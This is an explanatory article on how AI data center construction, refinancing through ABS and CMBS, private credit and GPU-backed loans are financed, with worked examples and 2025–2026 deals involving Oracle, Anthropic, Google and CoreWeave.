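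Cleary Gottlieb warns that a long construction delay can let the tenant end the lease and can also undo a guarantee that depends on the lease. Lenders therefore examine the contractor's experience and the money set aside for cost overruns, as well as the tenant's credit rating.

### A worked loan for 100 megawatts

Landlords quote data center rents per kilowatt of electrical capacity per month. In northern Virginia, the world's largest market, leases of more than 4 megawatts cost $130 to $190 in 2025, up from $110 to $150 in 2024, according to the Moody's text on BeBeez. Atlanta's average rent rose by nearly 39 percent between 2023 and 2025. Moody's attributes the increases to strong demand and the higher cost of newer buildings.

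Suppose a hyperscaler leases 100 megawatts, or 100,000 kilowatts, at $160:

100,000 × $160 × 12 months = $192 million a year

Beardsley puts the cost of building out a campus at $12 million to $14 million per megawatt. Cleary Gottlieb gives $8 million to $14 million for the building alone, and S&P Global (2025) about $15 million, without the power supply or the servers. At $13 million, the data center costs $1.3 billion. Assume that lenders provide 80 percent of this, or $1.04 billion, at 6 percent interest, and that the borrower repays them in 15 equal annual instalments once the rent begins. (The 80 percent and the 6 percent are assumptions for this example.) If D is the debt, r the interest rate and n the number of payments, the annual payment is:

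D·r ÷ (1 − (1 + r)^−n) = $1.04 billion × 0.06 ÷ (1 − 1.06^−15) ≈ $107 million

The rent covers the payment 1.8 times. Lenders call this the debt service coverage ratio, and anything below 1 means that the rent doesn't cover the payment. The ratio moves with each assumption:

| Change to the example | Annual payment | Rent ÷ payment |
|---|---|---|
| None | $107 million | 1.8 |
| Rent of $130 per kilowatt | $107 million | 1.5 |
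| Rent of $190 per kilowatt | $107 million | 2.1 |
| Building cost of $15 million per megawatt | $124 million | 1.6 |
| Interest rate of 8 percent | $122 million | 1.6 |
| Two years of construction interest added to the loan | $114 million | 1.7 |

The last row is calculated as if the borrower draws the loan evenly over two years. The borrower then owes half of the $1.04 billion on average, and the interest comes to about $62 million.

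Rents also rise during the lease, typically by 2 to 3.5 percent a year. At 2 percent, the tenant in the example would pay $253 million in the 15th year, 2.4 times the unchanged loan payment.

None of these changes brings the ratio close to 1. For a lender to such a project, rent that starts late or stops is a bigger risk than rent that is slightly too low.

### What is left when the lease ends?

A borrower can lower its annual payments by repaying only part of the loan during the lease and the rest in one sum at the end. For example, it might set its payments as if it had 30 years to repay, even though the loan falls due after 15, when the lease expires.

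| | Repaid within the 15-year lease | 30-year schedule, due after 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Annual payment | $107 million | $76 million |
| Rent ÷ payment | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| Owed when the lease ends | nothing | $734 million |
| Total interest | $566 million | $827 million |

The second loan is riskier, even though its coverage ratio is better every year. After 15 years, the borrower still owes 71 percent of the original debt and has no tenant under contract. If the tenant renews at a similar rent, the borrower will easily find a new loan. But the building might be out of date, a new tenant might pay only $80 per kilowatt, and lenders might want 9 percent interest. Repaying the remaining $734 million over another 15 years would then cost $91 million a year, against rent of $96 million. Few lenders would accept so small a margin, so the existing ones might have to extend the loan or take a loss.

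Moody's found that a growing number of new financings can repay all their construction debt within the first lease term. It expected first terms to keep lengthening beyond 15 years to allow this. Insurers and infrastructure funds will lend to such projects because the signed lease covers every debt payment. Meta's Hyperion data center has a first term of only four years, so it needed a guarantee from Meta.

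A borrower with a long lease still faces refinancing risk if the loan is short. S&P Global says banks have to take more of a five-year view of facilities that train AI models, because GPUs lose value. If the loan in the example fell due after two years of construction and three of rent, the borrower would still owe about $898 million and would have to find a new lender. It could offer that lender 12 more years of contracted rent, so it would be in a much stronger position than if the lease had expired.

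### How banks share out the loans

International banking standards generally limit a bank's exposure to one borrower or group of connected borrowers to 25 percent of its core capital, and banks' own limits are usually tighter. The concentration risk that Moody's described makes these limits harder to apply, because a bank that lends to three sites leased to Oracle has three borrowers that all depend on one tenant.

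Banks usually share loans this large through syndication, in which a few lead banks arrange the loan, bring in others and then sell parts of it to more lenders. At Project Jupiter, the lead banks were Sumitomo Mitsui, BNP Paribas, Goldman Sachs and Mitsubishi UFJ. If 20 banks split $18 billion evenly, each would lend $900 million, which is still a very large loan to one project. If they can't find enough buyers, the banks have to keep more of the loan than they planned, which leaves them less room to lend to the next project.

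A bank can also keep the loans and pay investors to absorb part of the losses, in a deal called a significant risk transfer. It sells the investors notes and repays them less if the loans go bad. Suppose a bank has $5 billion of data center loans and sells $500 million of notes that cover the first losses. If the loans lose $200 million, the investors get back $300 million and the bank loses nothing. If the loans lose $700 million, the investors lose all $500 million and the bank loses $200 million. The investors earn a high interest rate in return, and regulators may let the bank hold less capital against the loans.

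Fortune (2025) reported in December that Morgan Stanley had held preliminary talks about such a deal for AI infrastructure loans. Deals backed by data centers were still a small part of that market, and the talks might not have led to a deal.

The third option is to bring in lenders with different limits. *Debt markets evolve as data center boom builds*, by the law firm White & Case, describes loans that combine the terms of project finance and property lending, so that insurers and other investors see familiar protections. Project finance usually requires the borrower to keep passing financial tests. Property loans often have a cash-flow sweep, which sends spare rent to the lenders instead of the owner.

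Private credit typically costs 1.5 to 2 percentage points more than a bank construction loan. In the worked example, that would add $11 million to $14 million to the annual payment and reduce the coverage ratio to about 1.6. A project with a strong tenant can afford this, so banks' limits make construction more expensive but needn't stop it on their own.

### Three large loans

Oracle's data centers account for some of the largest construction loans of 2025. Project Jupiter and two other Oracle sites, Project Lighthouse in Wisconsin and Project Frontier in Texas, raised more than $56 billion from dozens of banks, according to 星島日報's *銀行甩賣AI數據中心債務* (2026). That equals 46 percent of S&P Global's estimate for all US data center properties that year, although the estimate may not include all three. The largest 2026 example covered here is a planned campus for Anthropic in Hubbard, Texas, and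 *Bankernas AI-larm* (Colliander, 2026) gives its terms.

| Site | User of the capacity | Debt | Main terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project Jupiter, New Mexico | OpenAI, through Oracle | about $18 billion | project finance loan from about 20 banks, November 2025; Oracle's lease |
| Lighthouse and Frontier | OpenAI, through Oracle | about $38 billion | JPMorgan Chase led the lending; Oracle's lease |
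| Hubbard, Texas | Anthropic | about $15 billion | $14 billion bridge loan plus a revolving credit line, in advanced talks in July 2026; Google's guarantee |

A bridge loan is a short-term loan that the borrower intends to replace. In Hubbard, the banks planned to refinance the debt in the bond market as soon as the developer, Nexus Data Centers, had drawn it. That would let the banks make other loans and leave bond investors with most of the construction risk.

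The Oracle loans were harder to sell. JPMorgan Chase found fewer buyers for the last pieces of the $38 billion, according to Briefly's *Oracle and OpenAI's data center buildout requires billions in debt*. A person familiar with the sale said it had gone well overall, but that banks and institutional investors had become wary of too much exposure to Oracle. By August 2026, banks had spent months looking for buyers for more than $50 billion of construction debt tied to Oracle, Colliander reports, citing the Financial Times. They were also offering stakes to private lenders that specialize in commercial property, according to PERE Credit's *Real estate private credit gets its chance*.

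A healthy loan trades close to 100 cents on the dollar, but in September banks privately quoted 89 to 91 cents for Project Jupiter's loan (钛媒体's *甲骨文180亿美元数据中心债务因地方反对而承压*), and by mid-November sellers expected about 85. The Wisconsin and Texas loans were still above 90.

In November, the Dutch bank ING put a dozen data center loans worth about $500 million up for auction at once, with sealed bids due on the 19th. Ehsan (2026) notes in *A Wall Street Mystery Seller Is Now Trying to Dump $500 Million* that banks usually sell such loans quietly and one at a time. ING's list included a $25 million piece of the Project Jupiter debt. Société Générale was trying to sell another $300 million in loans for the Wisconsin and Texas sites.

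These two sales are weak evidence that lenders are panicking. They total $800 million, most of ING's loans are unrelated to Oracle, and people familiar with the sales described them as ordinary portfolio management. The larger backlog and the price of the New Mexico loan are more worrying. An investor who pays 85 cents on the dollar for a five-year loan with 6 percent interest earns nearly 10 percent a year if the borrower repays in full at the end. That investor has little reason to pay full price for a new 6 percent loan to a similar project. Discounts on existing loans therefore raise the cost of borrowing for new projects, even if no borrower has missed a payment.

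On 8 November, EconoTimes' *ECB Considers Review of Banks’ Data Center Lending Risks* (2026) reported that the European Central Bank (ECB) was considering a review of data center lending, possibly with on-site inspections of banks' cash-flow estimates, collateral and provisions for defaults. Ten days later, 星島日報 reported that the ECB and the Bank of England had both begun reviews.

Developers are still asking to borrow more. Blue Owl's data center business, Stack, was seeking a loan of about $5.9 billion in July, months after a $2.1 billion deal, according to *Blue Owl's Stack seeks a $5.9bn loan* (Stanciuc, 2026).

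### The construction risks that tenants now accept

In the worked example, once the borrower has drawn the whole loan, each month of delay costs about $5 million in interest and postpones $16 million of rent. Under a traditional lease, a late grid connection can leave the borrower with a finished building, a growing debt and no income. If the tenant waives the power requirement, rent starts as soon as the developer finishes the building, even if the utility is late.

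Tenants can take on the risk of higher costs too. White & Case says hyperscalers usually bear overruns and delays in the joint ventures they form with private credit firms. The rating agency Fitch says developers recover overruns through higher rent, according to GlobalCapital's *More protections in place for data center construction, Fitch says*. If the building in the example cost 10 percent more and the developer borrowed all of the extra $130 million, the developer would need about $13 million more a year to repay the debt, or $11 per kilowatt a month.

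Project Jupiter has tested this arrangement. According to Reuters' source, Oracle is responsible for securing the power, pays the debt costs and can't end the lease under any circumstances. In the summer of 2026, New Mexico's land commissioner rejected part of the project's plans. That September, Oracle sent Blue Owl's developer a force majeure notice, which a company uses when events outside its control may prevent it from fulfilling a contract. Oracle had told investors on 10 September that the site was "definitely on track", and it continued to say so after the notice became public two weeks later.

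Oracle pays a lower rent during development, and the notice lets it keep paying that rent for longer if the site is late. The lease stays in force, and the higher rent would start later but last as long as planned. Blue Owl earns 9 percent a year on its $3 billion during development and expects about 11 percent afterwards, so a year's delay would cost it around $60 million in that year. Bloomberg had described the notice more starkly, as an attempt to delay payments if the campus doesn't open in 2028.

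If Reuters' source is right, the lenders have most of the protection they could ask for, but the price of their loan still fell. Buyers may doubt that the site will get power, or doubt Oracle, the weakest of the large companies that accept such risks.

Oracle's own bondholders may see the notice differently. Peck (2026) points out in *The AI borrowing binge is back in the spotlight* that they should take some comfort if hyperscalers can back away from data center commitments. Any rent Oracle postpones stays available to pay its other debts, at the expense of the project's owners and perhaps its lenders.

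### How AI start-ups borrow a stronger company's credit

OpenAI and Anthropic use a great deal of data center capacity, but a lender making a 15-year loan has to consider whether either company will still be paying rent in 2041. A financially stronger company can take on the risk that the start-up stops paying in one of two ways.

Another company can be the tenant in place of the one that will use the data center, as Microsoft and Oracle have done for OpenAI. Oracle leases a campus in New Mexico and sells the computing power to OpenAI under a contract worth $300 billion.

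Alternatively, the start-up signs the lease and the stronger company guarantees it. In Hubbard, Google would guarantee Anthropic's rent and its power contracts, according to Techstrong IT. *Google is backstopping a $15 billion loan* (Tolomia, 2026) reported that Google expected a stake of about 20 percent in the project in return. Google would pay only if Anthropic didn't, so it might get the stake without spending anything.

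Bitcoin miners have used the second method to enter the business. They already have large connections to the power grid, which a new developer might wait years for, but they have little experience as landlords and weak credit. Their tenants are often neoclouds, which are weak as well. Moody's rated three of these projects below investment grade in January:

| Borrower | Owner | Moody's rating |
|---|---|---|
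| WULF Compute | TeraWulf | Ba2 |
| Cipher Compute | Cipher Mining | Ba3 |
| Flash Compute | TeraWulf and the neocloud Fluidstack | Ba3 |

Morgan Stanley collected billions of dollars in orders for TeraWulf's and Cipher's bonds by attaching a guarantee from Google, according to Advisor Perspectives (2025). In December 2025, a company owned by TeraWulf and Fluidstack (presumably Flash Compute) offered $1.28 billion of five-year secured notes for a site in Abernathy, Texas, according to Bloomberg's *Morgan Stanley Offers More Junk Debt for Google-Tied Project* (2025).

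Even so, these projects have far lower credit ratings than Google's parent, Alphabet. One likely reason is that a rent guarantee doesn't protect investors until the tenant owes rent. In Hubbard, Google's guarantee takes effect only when the data center is complete, so investors bear the risk of delays and overruns until then. Colliander reports that the bonds were likely to get a speculative rating. Global Data Center Hub, a research service, argues that the banks in Hubbard are really lending against Google's balance sheet, which is a fair description only once the campus is finished.

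Many of the miners' sites are also in remote places with cheap power. These suit training AI models but may be less suitable for inference, which means running finished models for users, because distance slows the response. If the first tenant left, the owner might struggle to find another, and five-year notes have to be refinanced long before a 15-year lease would have repaid them.

Lenders don't yet seem willing to finance projects of this size on OpenAI's or Anthropic's credit alone. In January, Moody's expected long-term leases to keep relying on a large technology company, directly or indirectly, and Anthropic still needed Google's support in July. Oracle's promise already applies during construction, but Oracle is a much weaker company than Google. Google's guarantee in Hubbard won't start until construction is finished.

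## Who holds the debt once a data center is running?

The construction loan becomes safer once the tenant starts paying rent, but the bank usually wants its money back to lend to the next project. Metcalf (2026) explains in *Straddling two structures* that developers therefore often replace the loan with money from bond investors or insurers, which frees up bank credit for more construction. In the earlier example of a 100-megawatt data center, the bank would recover its $1.04 billion, and the new investors would rely on $192 million of annual rent.

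The timing also suits the new investors, many of whom don't want to judge whether a contractor will finish on time or a utility will deliver the power. Those questions are settled once the building is finished and has a paying tenant.

In January, Moody's expected US developers to refinance in three markets: asset-backed securities (ABS), commercial mortgage-backed securities (CMBS) and private credit. They can also sell corporate bonds or take out another bank loan. Callahan (2026), in *How Data Center ABS and CMBS Fit in a Broader Financing Ecosystem*, says the choice depends on price, the size of the deal, the owner's aims and investor demand. (Her employer, the Structured Finance Association, represents the securitization industry.)

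### How an ABS deal works

The developer puts its finished data centers into companies that do little besides own them, which protects the data centers from the debts of its other businesses. A special-purpose vehicle owns these companies and sells notes to investors to repay the construction loan. As security, it pledges its shares in the companies, the mortgages, the leases and the rent, according to the *Data Center E-Primer* (2026) from CREFC, a trade group for commercial property finance.

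The pool of leases can include many tenants or just one. In January 2026, the developer DataBank sold $665 million of notes backed by 36 data centers with about 1,750 tenants. In July, Cloud Capital raised $520 million against a single 80-megawatt building with one tenant, according to W.Media's *Cloud Capital closes US$ 520 million ABS financing deal for data center* (2026). Three agencies rated that deal AAA, while Moody's gave DataBank's main notes a provisional A3. Cloud Capital's deal probably rated higher partly because the company borrowed only $6.5 million per megawatt, about half of what JLL's Beardsley says a campus costs to build.

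The vehicle usually sells its notes in layers. Rent pays the running costs first, then the senior notes, then the junior notes, and the owner gets what is left. Losses run in the opposite direction. Proximo's *Serverfarm closes 589m ABS for US data centres* describes a deal with $543 million of notes rated A- and $46 million rated BBB-. Suppose the data centers were worth $850 million when the notes were sold (an invented figure), and the vehicle later had to sell them to repay investors. Ignoring costs and unpaid interest, the money would be divided like this:

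| Sale price | A- notes receive | BBB- notes receive | Owner receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| $850 million | $543 million | $46 million | $261 million |
| $600 million | $543 million | $46 million | $11 million |
| $560 million | $543 million | $17 million | nothing |
| $500 million | $500 million | nothing | nothing |

The value has to fall by 31 percent before any investor in the notes loses money. After that, the junior notes lose value quickly. At a price of $560 million, the shortfall is only 5 percent of total debt, but holders of the BBB- notes lose 63 percent of their investment.

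Most deals also have early-warning triggers. In some that Moody's rated, the vehicle has to hold back the owner's share of the cash if income falls below 1.35 times the debt payments, and starts repaying the notes early if income falls below 1.2 times. Most vehicles keep a cash reserve in case a tenant leaves, often large enough to last six to 12 months.

Investors expect repayment on a set date, often after five years, when the vehicle is supposed to sell new notes to pay off the old ones. Missing this date is not a default, but the interest rate typically rises and spare cash goes toward repaying the notes until a final legal deadline, which was 15 years after the sale in the first European deal. When Moody's tests whether investors would get their money back by that deadline, it counts the land's value but gives the building none, because it can't tell what such a building will be worth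 so far ahead. Some other agencies do give the building a value.

Many of these vehicles are master trusts, which let the owner add buildings and sell more notes. The developer Vantage sold £600 million of notes backed by UK data centers in 2024 and another £254 million in January 2026, according to *Latham Advises on Vantage Data Centers’ Further £254 Million Issuance* (2026), published by the law firm that advised the underwriters.

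### How a single-borrower CMBS deal works

In a CMBS deal, a bank makes an ordinary mortgage loan to a property's owner and sells the loan to a trust, which pays for it by selling bonds in layers. The lowest layer again takes the first losses. Most data center CMBS are single-asset, single-borrower deals, in which one large mortgage backs all the bonds. Coen (2026), in *Blue Owl Preps $513M CMBS Data Center Deal*, reported in November that Blue Owl was using one to buy a new data center in northern Virginia that Amazon leases. Despite the name, a single-asset deal can cover several properties with the same owner. Blackstone's data center company, QTS, borrowed about $3.5 billion against roughly 10 sites in November 2025.

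The borrower usually repays little of the principal before the loan falls due. Suppose it has a five-year, interest-only loan of $500 million at 6 percent. It pays $30 million a year in interest and still owes the full $500 million when the loan matures. If the building is then worth $450 million, no careful lender will refinance the whole loan. The borrower has to put in its own money, get an extension or let the trust sell the building. In a sale, the bondholders who are repaid last would lose at least $50 million.

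CMBS investors therefore depend more than ABS investors on the building's value on one particular date, and nobody has much experience valuing old AI data centers. 金融界's *数据中心热潮重塑美国商业地产债市 投资者面临风险定价难题* (2026) quotes Alex Killick of CWCapital, which reassesses CMBS loans on offices and hotels every day. Killick asked how he was supposed to do the same for a data center in two years, and CWCapital is developing a new stress test to answer that question.

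### Did 2026 bring the new highs Moody's expected?

In January, Moody's estimated that 2025 issuance in the United States included about $15 billion of data center asset-backed securities (ABS) and $11 billion of single-borrower commercial mortgage-backed securities (CMBS), with the CMBS figure up from $3 billion in 2024. It expected both markets to reach new highs in 2026. The figures below for 2021 to 2025 come from CREFC. Those for 2026 come from JPMorgan, as reported by the Chinese financial site 华尔街见闻.

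| Year | ABS | Single-borrower CMBS | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $6.2 billion | $3.2 billion | $9.4 billion |
| 2022 | $1.0 billion | $0.3 billion | $1.3 billion |
| 2023 | $5.9 billion | $2.7 billion | $8.6 billion |
| 2024 | $8.4 billion | $3.0 billion | $11.4 billion |
| 2025 | about $15 billion | about $11 billion | about $26 billion |
| 2026, to August | $11.6 billion | $4.9 billion | $16.5 billion |

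Moody's was probably right about ABS and wrong about CMBS. At the pace of the first eight months of 2026, ABS issuance would reach a record of about $18 billion for the year, but CMBS issuance would end below $8 billion. The total would be almost the same as in 2025. One very large deal could still change the CMBS result, but in mid-September 金融界 put CMBS issuance since the start of 2025 at about $17 billion, which implies only about $6 billion for 2026 by then.

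Other forecasters were further off. GlobalCapital's *US data center CMBS issuance could double in 2026* (2025) reported that analysts expected nearly $20 billion.

The data center share of commercial mortgage-backed securities (CMBS) fell from 7.1 percent in 2025 to about 4 percent, even though total CMBS issuance in July was running 21 percent ahead of the year before, according to CREFC's *CRE Securitized Debt Update* (2026). Single-borrower deals made up 76 percent of all CMBS through September, according to Mulcahy's *SASBs Dominate Conduits 3 to 1 in 2026 CMBS Market* (2026).

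Cost may be part of the explanation. In July, the safest fixed-rate data center bonds paid 1.59 percentage points more than the benchmark rate, while the safest single-borrower bonds on some other kinds of property paid as little as 0.85 points more. JPMorgan attributed the wider margins on data center commercial mortgage-backed securities (CMBS) to the large amount of AI debt in other markets and to higher borrowing against each property. The bank had become more selective even about AAA bonds, although it still thought some paid well for the risk.

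Bond supply could pick up again. *SEC exemption clears path for more data-center asset-backed bonds* (Almazora, 2026) reported in August that SEC staff had eased the securitization rules for data centers.

The European deals that Moody's expected did appear. Until the end of 2025, Vantage was the only company to have securitized data centers in Europe. Three others followed in 2026:

- In February, Yondr sold £532 million of notes on two buildings in Slough, near London. Linklaters (2026), the law firm that advised it, says this was the first European data center ABS to get an AA rating.
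- In March, EdgeConneX refinanced Dutch data centers with a mortgage that lasts 25 years, which avoids the usual refinancing after five.
- In July, Equinix raised £280 million against two more data centers in Slough.

The last two are technically closer to CMBS than to ABS. The market is still tiny. The four public deals completed by May had raised only about €2.9 billion in total. Each country's tax and property law also poses its own problems, so the first deal in a new country takes a lot of legal work that competitors can later copy.

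Moody's was less certain about Asia-Pacific, where it thought a first ABS deal was possible in 2026. In March, Linklaters still described Asia's first widely sold data center securitization as a future event, and there is little sign that one has happened since. Owners there still rely on loans. The operator AirTrunk, for example, borrowed $1.24 billion to refinance and expand a campus in Tokyo.

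### A small part of the trillions

The $26 billion of ABS and CMBS sold in the US in 2025 equals about 4 percent of the $600 billion a year that Moody's January forecast implies. Meta's Hyperion project alone borrowed more, $27.3 billion. Callahan cites Barclays estimates that the average ABS deal is about $600 million and the average CMBS deal about $1.2 billion. A developer with an $18 billion construction loan therefore couldn't easily refinance it in either market.

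Even 4 percent overstates how much these markets add to construction budgets, because most of the money replaces earlier loans. Counting both the loan and the notes would count the same building twice. Securitization helps pay for new data centers mainly by letting banks lend the same money again.

Morgan Stanley expects ABS and CMBS to finance about $150 billion through 2028, a tenth of the $1.5 trillion of outside money in its forecast. The market for these securities would have to grow much faster to provide that much. Barclays counted $61 billion of data center securities outstanding by June 2026 and has considered a scenario in which the total reaches $180 billion by the end of 2028. To reach that total, issuers would have to sell almost $48 billion of new securities a year, nearly twice what they sold in 2025, in addition to any that only replace older ones.

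The market can also shrink suddenly. Issuance fell by 86 percent in 2022, a year of sharply rising interest rates. A developer whose construction loan came due that year would have needed another way to repay it.

### Limits on property types and tenants

Bond funds and insurers typically limit how much they invest in any one kind of property and in debt that depends on any one company. For example, a $10 billion fund that allows 2 percent per tenant can hold up to $200 million of bonds that rely on Microsoft's rent, however safe it thinks Microsoft is. Moody's warned in the text published on BeBeez that such limits might determine how much the market for data center commercial mortgage-backed securities (CMBS) can grow.

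Data centers reach these limits quickly because they have few large tenants. Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Meta and Oracle accounted for 73 percent of the capacity leased in the first 10 months of 2025, according to CREFC. Like the banks, a fund can therefore hold debt from several borrowers that all depend on the same tenant, and it may also own that tenant's ordinary bonds.

QTS sold $3.46 billion of CMBS in November 2025, a $750 million ABS in January and $1.95 billion more of CMBS in February. When it returned with another ABS in March, investors pushed back, according to GlobalCapital's *Rapid QTS data center deal both a warning and a sign* (2026). They said that tenants such as Microsoft and Meta weren't reason enough to keep buying from the same company, and QTS had to offer more interest.

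It can also be hard to tell whether a fund is near its limit, because tenants often insist on keeping their names and lease terms secret. Steven Jury, a portfolio manager at Axonic Capital, keeps data centers to a small share of the firm's investments and spreads them across tenants, uses and regions. He thinks the hardest thing to know is who will want these buildings in five, 10 or 20 years.

Borrowers can get around some limits by finding different buyers. GlobalCapital's *Equinix points to new audience for data centre CMBS* (2026) describes how Equinix marketed its deal to investors who normally buy corporate bonds, because some European funds that buy securitized debt aren't allowed to hold fixed-rate bonds. Equinix paid 1.3 percentage points above UK government debt, compared with 1.65 for Yondr's notes five months earlier. This brings in new money, but investors who classify the bond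 as corporate debt still depend on a building and its tenants for repayment.

### Green labels

A green label is another way to attract buyers. The borrower promises to spend the money on projects that meet environmental criteria. With sustainability-linked debt, the interest rate usually depends on whether the borrower meets a target. Venkataraman wrote in July that sustainable debt for data centers had more than doubled since 2023, mostly in North America, even though the wider market for labeled bonds there had shrunk. The data center company Switch put a green label on a $2.4 billion CMBS deal in 2025.

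Investors can tell little from the label about where the electricity comes from. Developers generally take whatever power they can get, and Venkataraman says even those that manage their emissions focus on efficiency first. Air cooling saves water but uses more electricity. Moody's sells opinions on whether such debt deserves its label, and it accepts a wide range of designs. None of this affects the order in which investors take losses.

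### Private credit

Life insurers and private credit funds can hold loans that would be hard to sell because, unlike banks, they don't have depositors who can withdraw their money at any time. A life insurer may hold premiums for decades before paying the money out, and pension funds and endowments commit money to private credit funds for years at a time. In return for holding these loans, insurers and funds expect a higher interest rate and more say over the terms. A 20-year lease to Microsoft may also provide income at about the right times for an insurer that owes pensions over the next 20 years.

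Private credit appeals to developers mainly because a few large lenders can provide billions of dollars without a public offering, as investors led by PIMCO did for Hyperion. Institutions can trade the Hyperion debt like a rated bond, so private credit and the bond market overlap.

Outside investors have become much more important. CREFC says technology companies paid for 80 percent of data center development themselves in 2021, but 60 percent involved institutional capital by 2025. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because a project that involves outside capital may still use a lot of the company's own money.

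Some newer private credit funds let investors withdraw money every few months, up to a limit, rather than tying it up for years. Suppose a $10 billion fund allows withdrawals of 5 percent a quarter and investors ask for 12 percent. The fund pays out $500 million, makes investors wait for the rest and probably stops making new loans to save cash. In January, Moody's described a similar chain of events in a study of a hypothetical 40 percent fall in AI-related valuations. If funds stop lending, a developer could struggle to refinance even if its tenant is paying on time.

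For now, the greater danger may be too much available financing. In *Data-centre debt faces a reckoning over leverage and refinancing*, Asthana (2026) reported on 1 December that competition to finance digital infrastructure was testing the protections lenders normally get. In Asia, investors may also be charging too little for the risk because they assume that borrowers will be able to refinance in a market where this is still unproven.

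## How are the chips financed?

Servers lose their value much sooner than the building that houses them, because tenants doing the most advanced work replace them about every four years. As an invented example, suppose a building costs $1 billion and each set of servers costs $2 billion. Over 16 years, the tenant would buy four sets for $8 billion, eight times the cost of the building.

Lenders want loans for chips repaid sooner than loans for buildings because servers are due for replacement after four years. With a 15-year loan at 6 percent and equal annual payments, the borrower would still owe 81 percent of the amount borrowed at that point.

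CoreWeave, whose ordinary bonds are expensive, relies on loans secured by its chips and its customers' contracts.

### How a GPU-backed loan works

CoreWeave uses delayed draw term loans (DDTLs), which let a borrower take the money in stages and repay it over a fixed term. It first signs a customer to a multi-year contract for computing and sets up a special-purpose vehicle for the deal. As the chips arrive, the vehicle draws on the loan to buy them from CoreWeave. The customer's payments go into a separate account for the deal, from which the lenders are paid before CoreWeave gets anything. If the payments stop, the lenders can claim the chips and the vehicle's other assets.

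CoreWeave's loans cover 60 to 90 percent of the cost of the equipment, according to *CoreWeave, the Sum of the Deals* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), a newsletter's reading of seven of the loan agreements. CoreWeave has to find the rest. Lenders advance more against a strong customer's contract. One agreement lets CoreWeave borrow 90 percent of the cost for one class of contract, reportedly Microsoft's, and 75 percent for the next, reportedly OpenAI's.

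Lenders also control how quickly the debt falls. Under two of the older loans, CoreWeave has to repay enough each quarter to keep the expected contract income at 1.4 times the remaining debt payments. If the loan would otherwise exceed a set share of the chips' depreciated cost, CoreWeave has to repay more. The newer loans have monthly payments on a schedule fixed at signing. Both methods are meant to repay the debt before the chips lose most of their value.

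A chip lender depends more on the borrower's skill than a building lender does. A data center's tenant usually runs its own servers, but a CoreWeave customer has to pay only if CoreWeave delivers working computing power, as Cape Fear Advisors (2026) points out in *CoreWeave*. Keeping the chips working takes constant repairs. McNulty (2026) in *Nobody knows what a used GPU cluster is worth* puts the failure rate of modern data center GPUs at roughly 9 percent a year, based on a technical report from Meta.

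Lenders who seized the chips would need someone to run them. Elon Musk's company xAI signed a $5 billion debt deal in 2025 that lets its lenders take over a cluster of 200,000 GPUs near Memphis and rent it out until they are repaid. McNulty doubts the lenders would want to, because the cluster's value depends partly on the engineers who know it, and those engineers could leave.

### CoreWeave's loans in 2026

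CoreWeave has arranged four of these loans in 2026. The interest rate is set at a margin above the secured overnight financing rate (SOFR), a benchmark for dollar loans.

| Loan | Date | Maximum | Margin over SOFR | Term | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDTL 4.0 | March | $8.5 billion | 2.25 points | six years | A3 from Moody's |
| DDTL 5.0 | May | $3.1 billion | 4.50 points | about 5.5 years | Ba2 from Moody's |
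| DDTL 5.5 | August | $2.6 billion | 5.50 points | about five years | Ba2 from Moody's |
| DDTL 4.5 | December | $4.3 billion | 3.00 points | six years | investment grade |

In March, CoreWeave called its DDTL 4.0 loan the first investment-grade financing backed by this kind of equipment and a customer contract. Part of the loan has a fixed rate of about 5.9 percent. The loan's A3 rating is six steps above the rating Moody's gave CoreWeave itself in January, even though the lenders have almost no claim on the company. They rely on the customer contract, which is reportedly with Meta. CoreWeave guarantees the May and August loans, but these depend on weaker or more varied customers and have much lower ratings.

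The December loan also relies on Meta's contract, and lenders placed more than $8 billion of orders for it, according to EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Sets Terms on $4.3 Billion GPU-Backed Loan as Stock Slips* (2026). Despite this demand, its margin is 0.75 percentage points higher than the March loan's.

Loans to the vehicles pay for only part of CoreWeave's growth. In the first nine months of 2026, the company's debt rose by $25.9 billion, but only $8 billion of that was in the vehicles. Most of the rest was unsecured notes, which CoreWeave said in November it would stop selling at current yields. An analyst quoted in *CoreWeave forecast rises as it rules out new unsecured debt for now* (Dina, 2026) called the company "a structurally challenged business", although its quarterly revenue had risen 168 percent to $3.66 billion.

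CoreWeave now plans to rely on GPU-backed loans, supplier credit, its own cash flow and customer prepayments. It expected to collect about $9 billion in prepayments and deposits within three months. A prepayment helps CoreWeave buy chips but reduces what the customer owes later, so some lenders subtract it when they value the contract.

The plan leaves little room for error, because the principal CoreWeave has to repay in 2027 rose from $6.2 billion to $11 billion in the third quarter. On 7 December, CoreWeave announced another $9.5 billion of funding. Less than half was a new loan, according to *CoreWeave, Who Borrowed, and Who Pays* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026). Another $3 billion came from Jane Street, a trading firm that is also a CoreWeave customer and received a right to buy shares.

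### When the loan outlasts the contract

The August loan, DDTL 5.5, carried a new kind of risk. CoreWeave (2026) said its earlier GPU-backed loans relied on customer contracts that lasted until the debt was due, while the contracts behind this one last about three years on average. When they end, CoreWeave has to renew them or find other customers to make the remaining payments.

Suppose a vehicle buys chips for $1 billion. It borrows $700 million at 9 percent and repays it in five equal annual payments of $180 million. After three years, it still owes $317 million. The lenders expected the chips to sell for $400 million by then, but resale prices have halved and they would fetch only $200 million. (The interest rate and resale values are invented, while the 70 percent loan matches the limit in DDTL 5.5.)

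| After three years | Customer signed for five years | Customer signed for three years |
|---|---|---|
| Still owed to lenders | $317 million | $317 million |
| Contract payments still to come | two years | none |
| Lenders' loss if the chips sell for $400 million | nothing | nothing |
| Lenders' loss if the chips sell for $200 million | nothing, if the customer keeps paying | $117 million |

The longer contract protects the lenders only as long as the customer pays. If the customer went bankrupt after three years, the lenders would lose the same $117 million.

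CoreWeave could also rent the chips to someone else. If each GPU cost $40,000, including its share of the server and network, the vehicle would own 25,000 of them. The new rent would have to cover electricity, repairs, staff and the loan payments, which would come to 82 cents per GPU-hour if every chip were rented all year.

The lenders could claim any shortfall from CoreWeave, which guarantees the loan. But if chip prices had halved, CoreWeave would probably be losing money on many other deals.

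*The Contracts Run Three Years. CoreWeave's Newest Debt Runs Five* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) compares this August loan with the one CoreWeave closed in May. Both have the same ratings, but the August loan costs one percentage point more, which the research service interprets as the first market price for the value of used GPUs. In the example, an extra point would earn the lenders about $22 million over five years, which compensates them for the risk of losing $117 million only if the chance of that loss is below roughly 18 percent.

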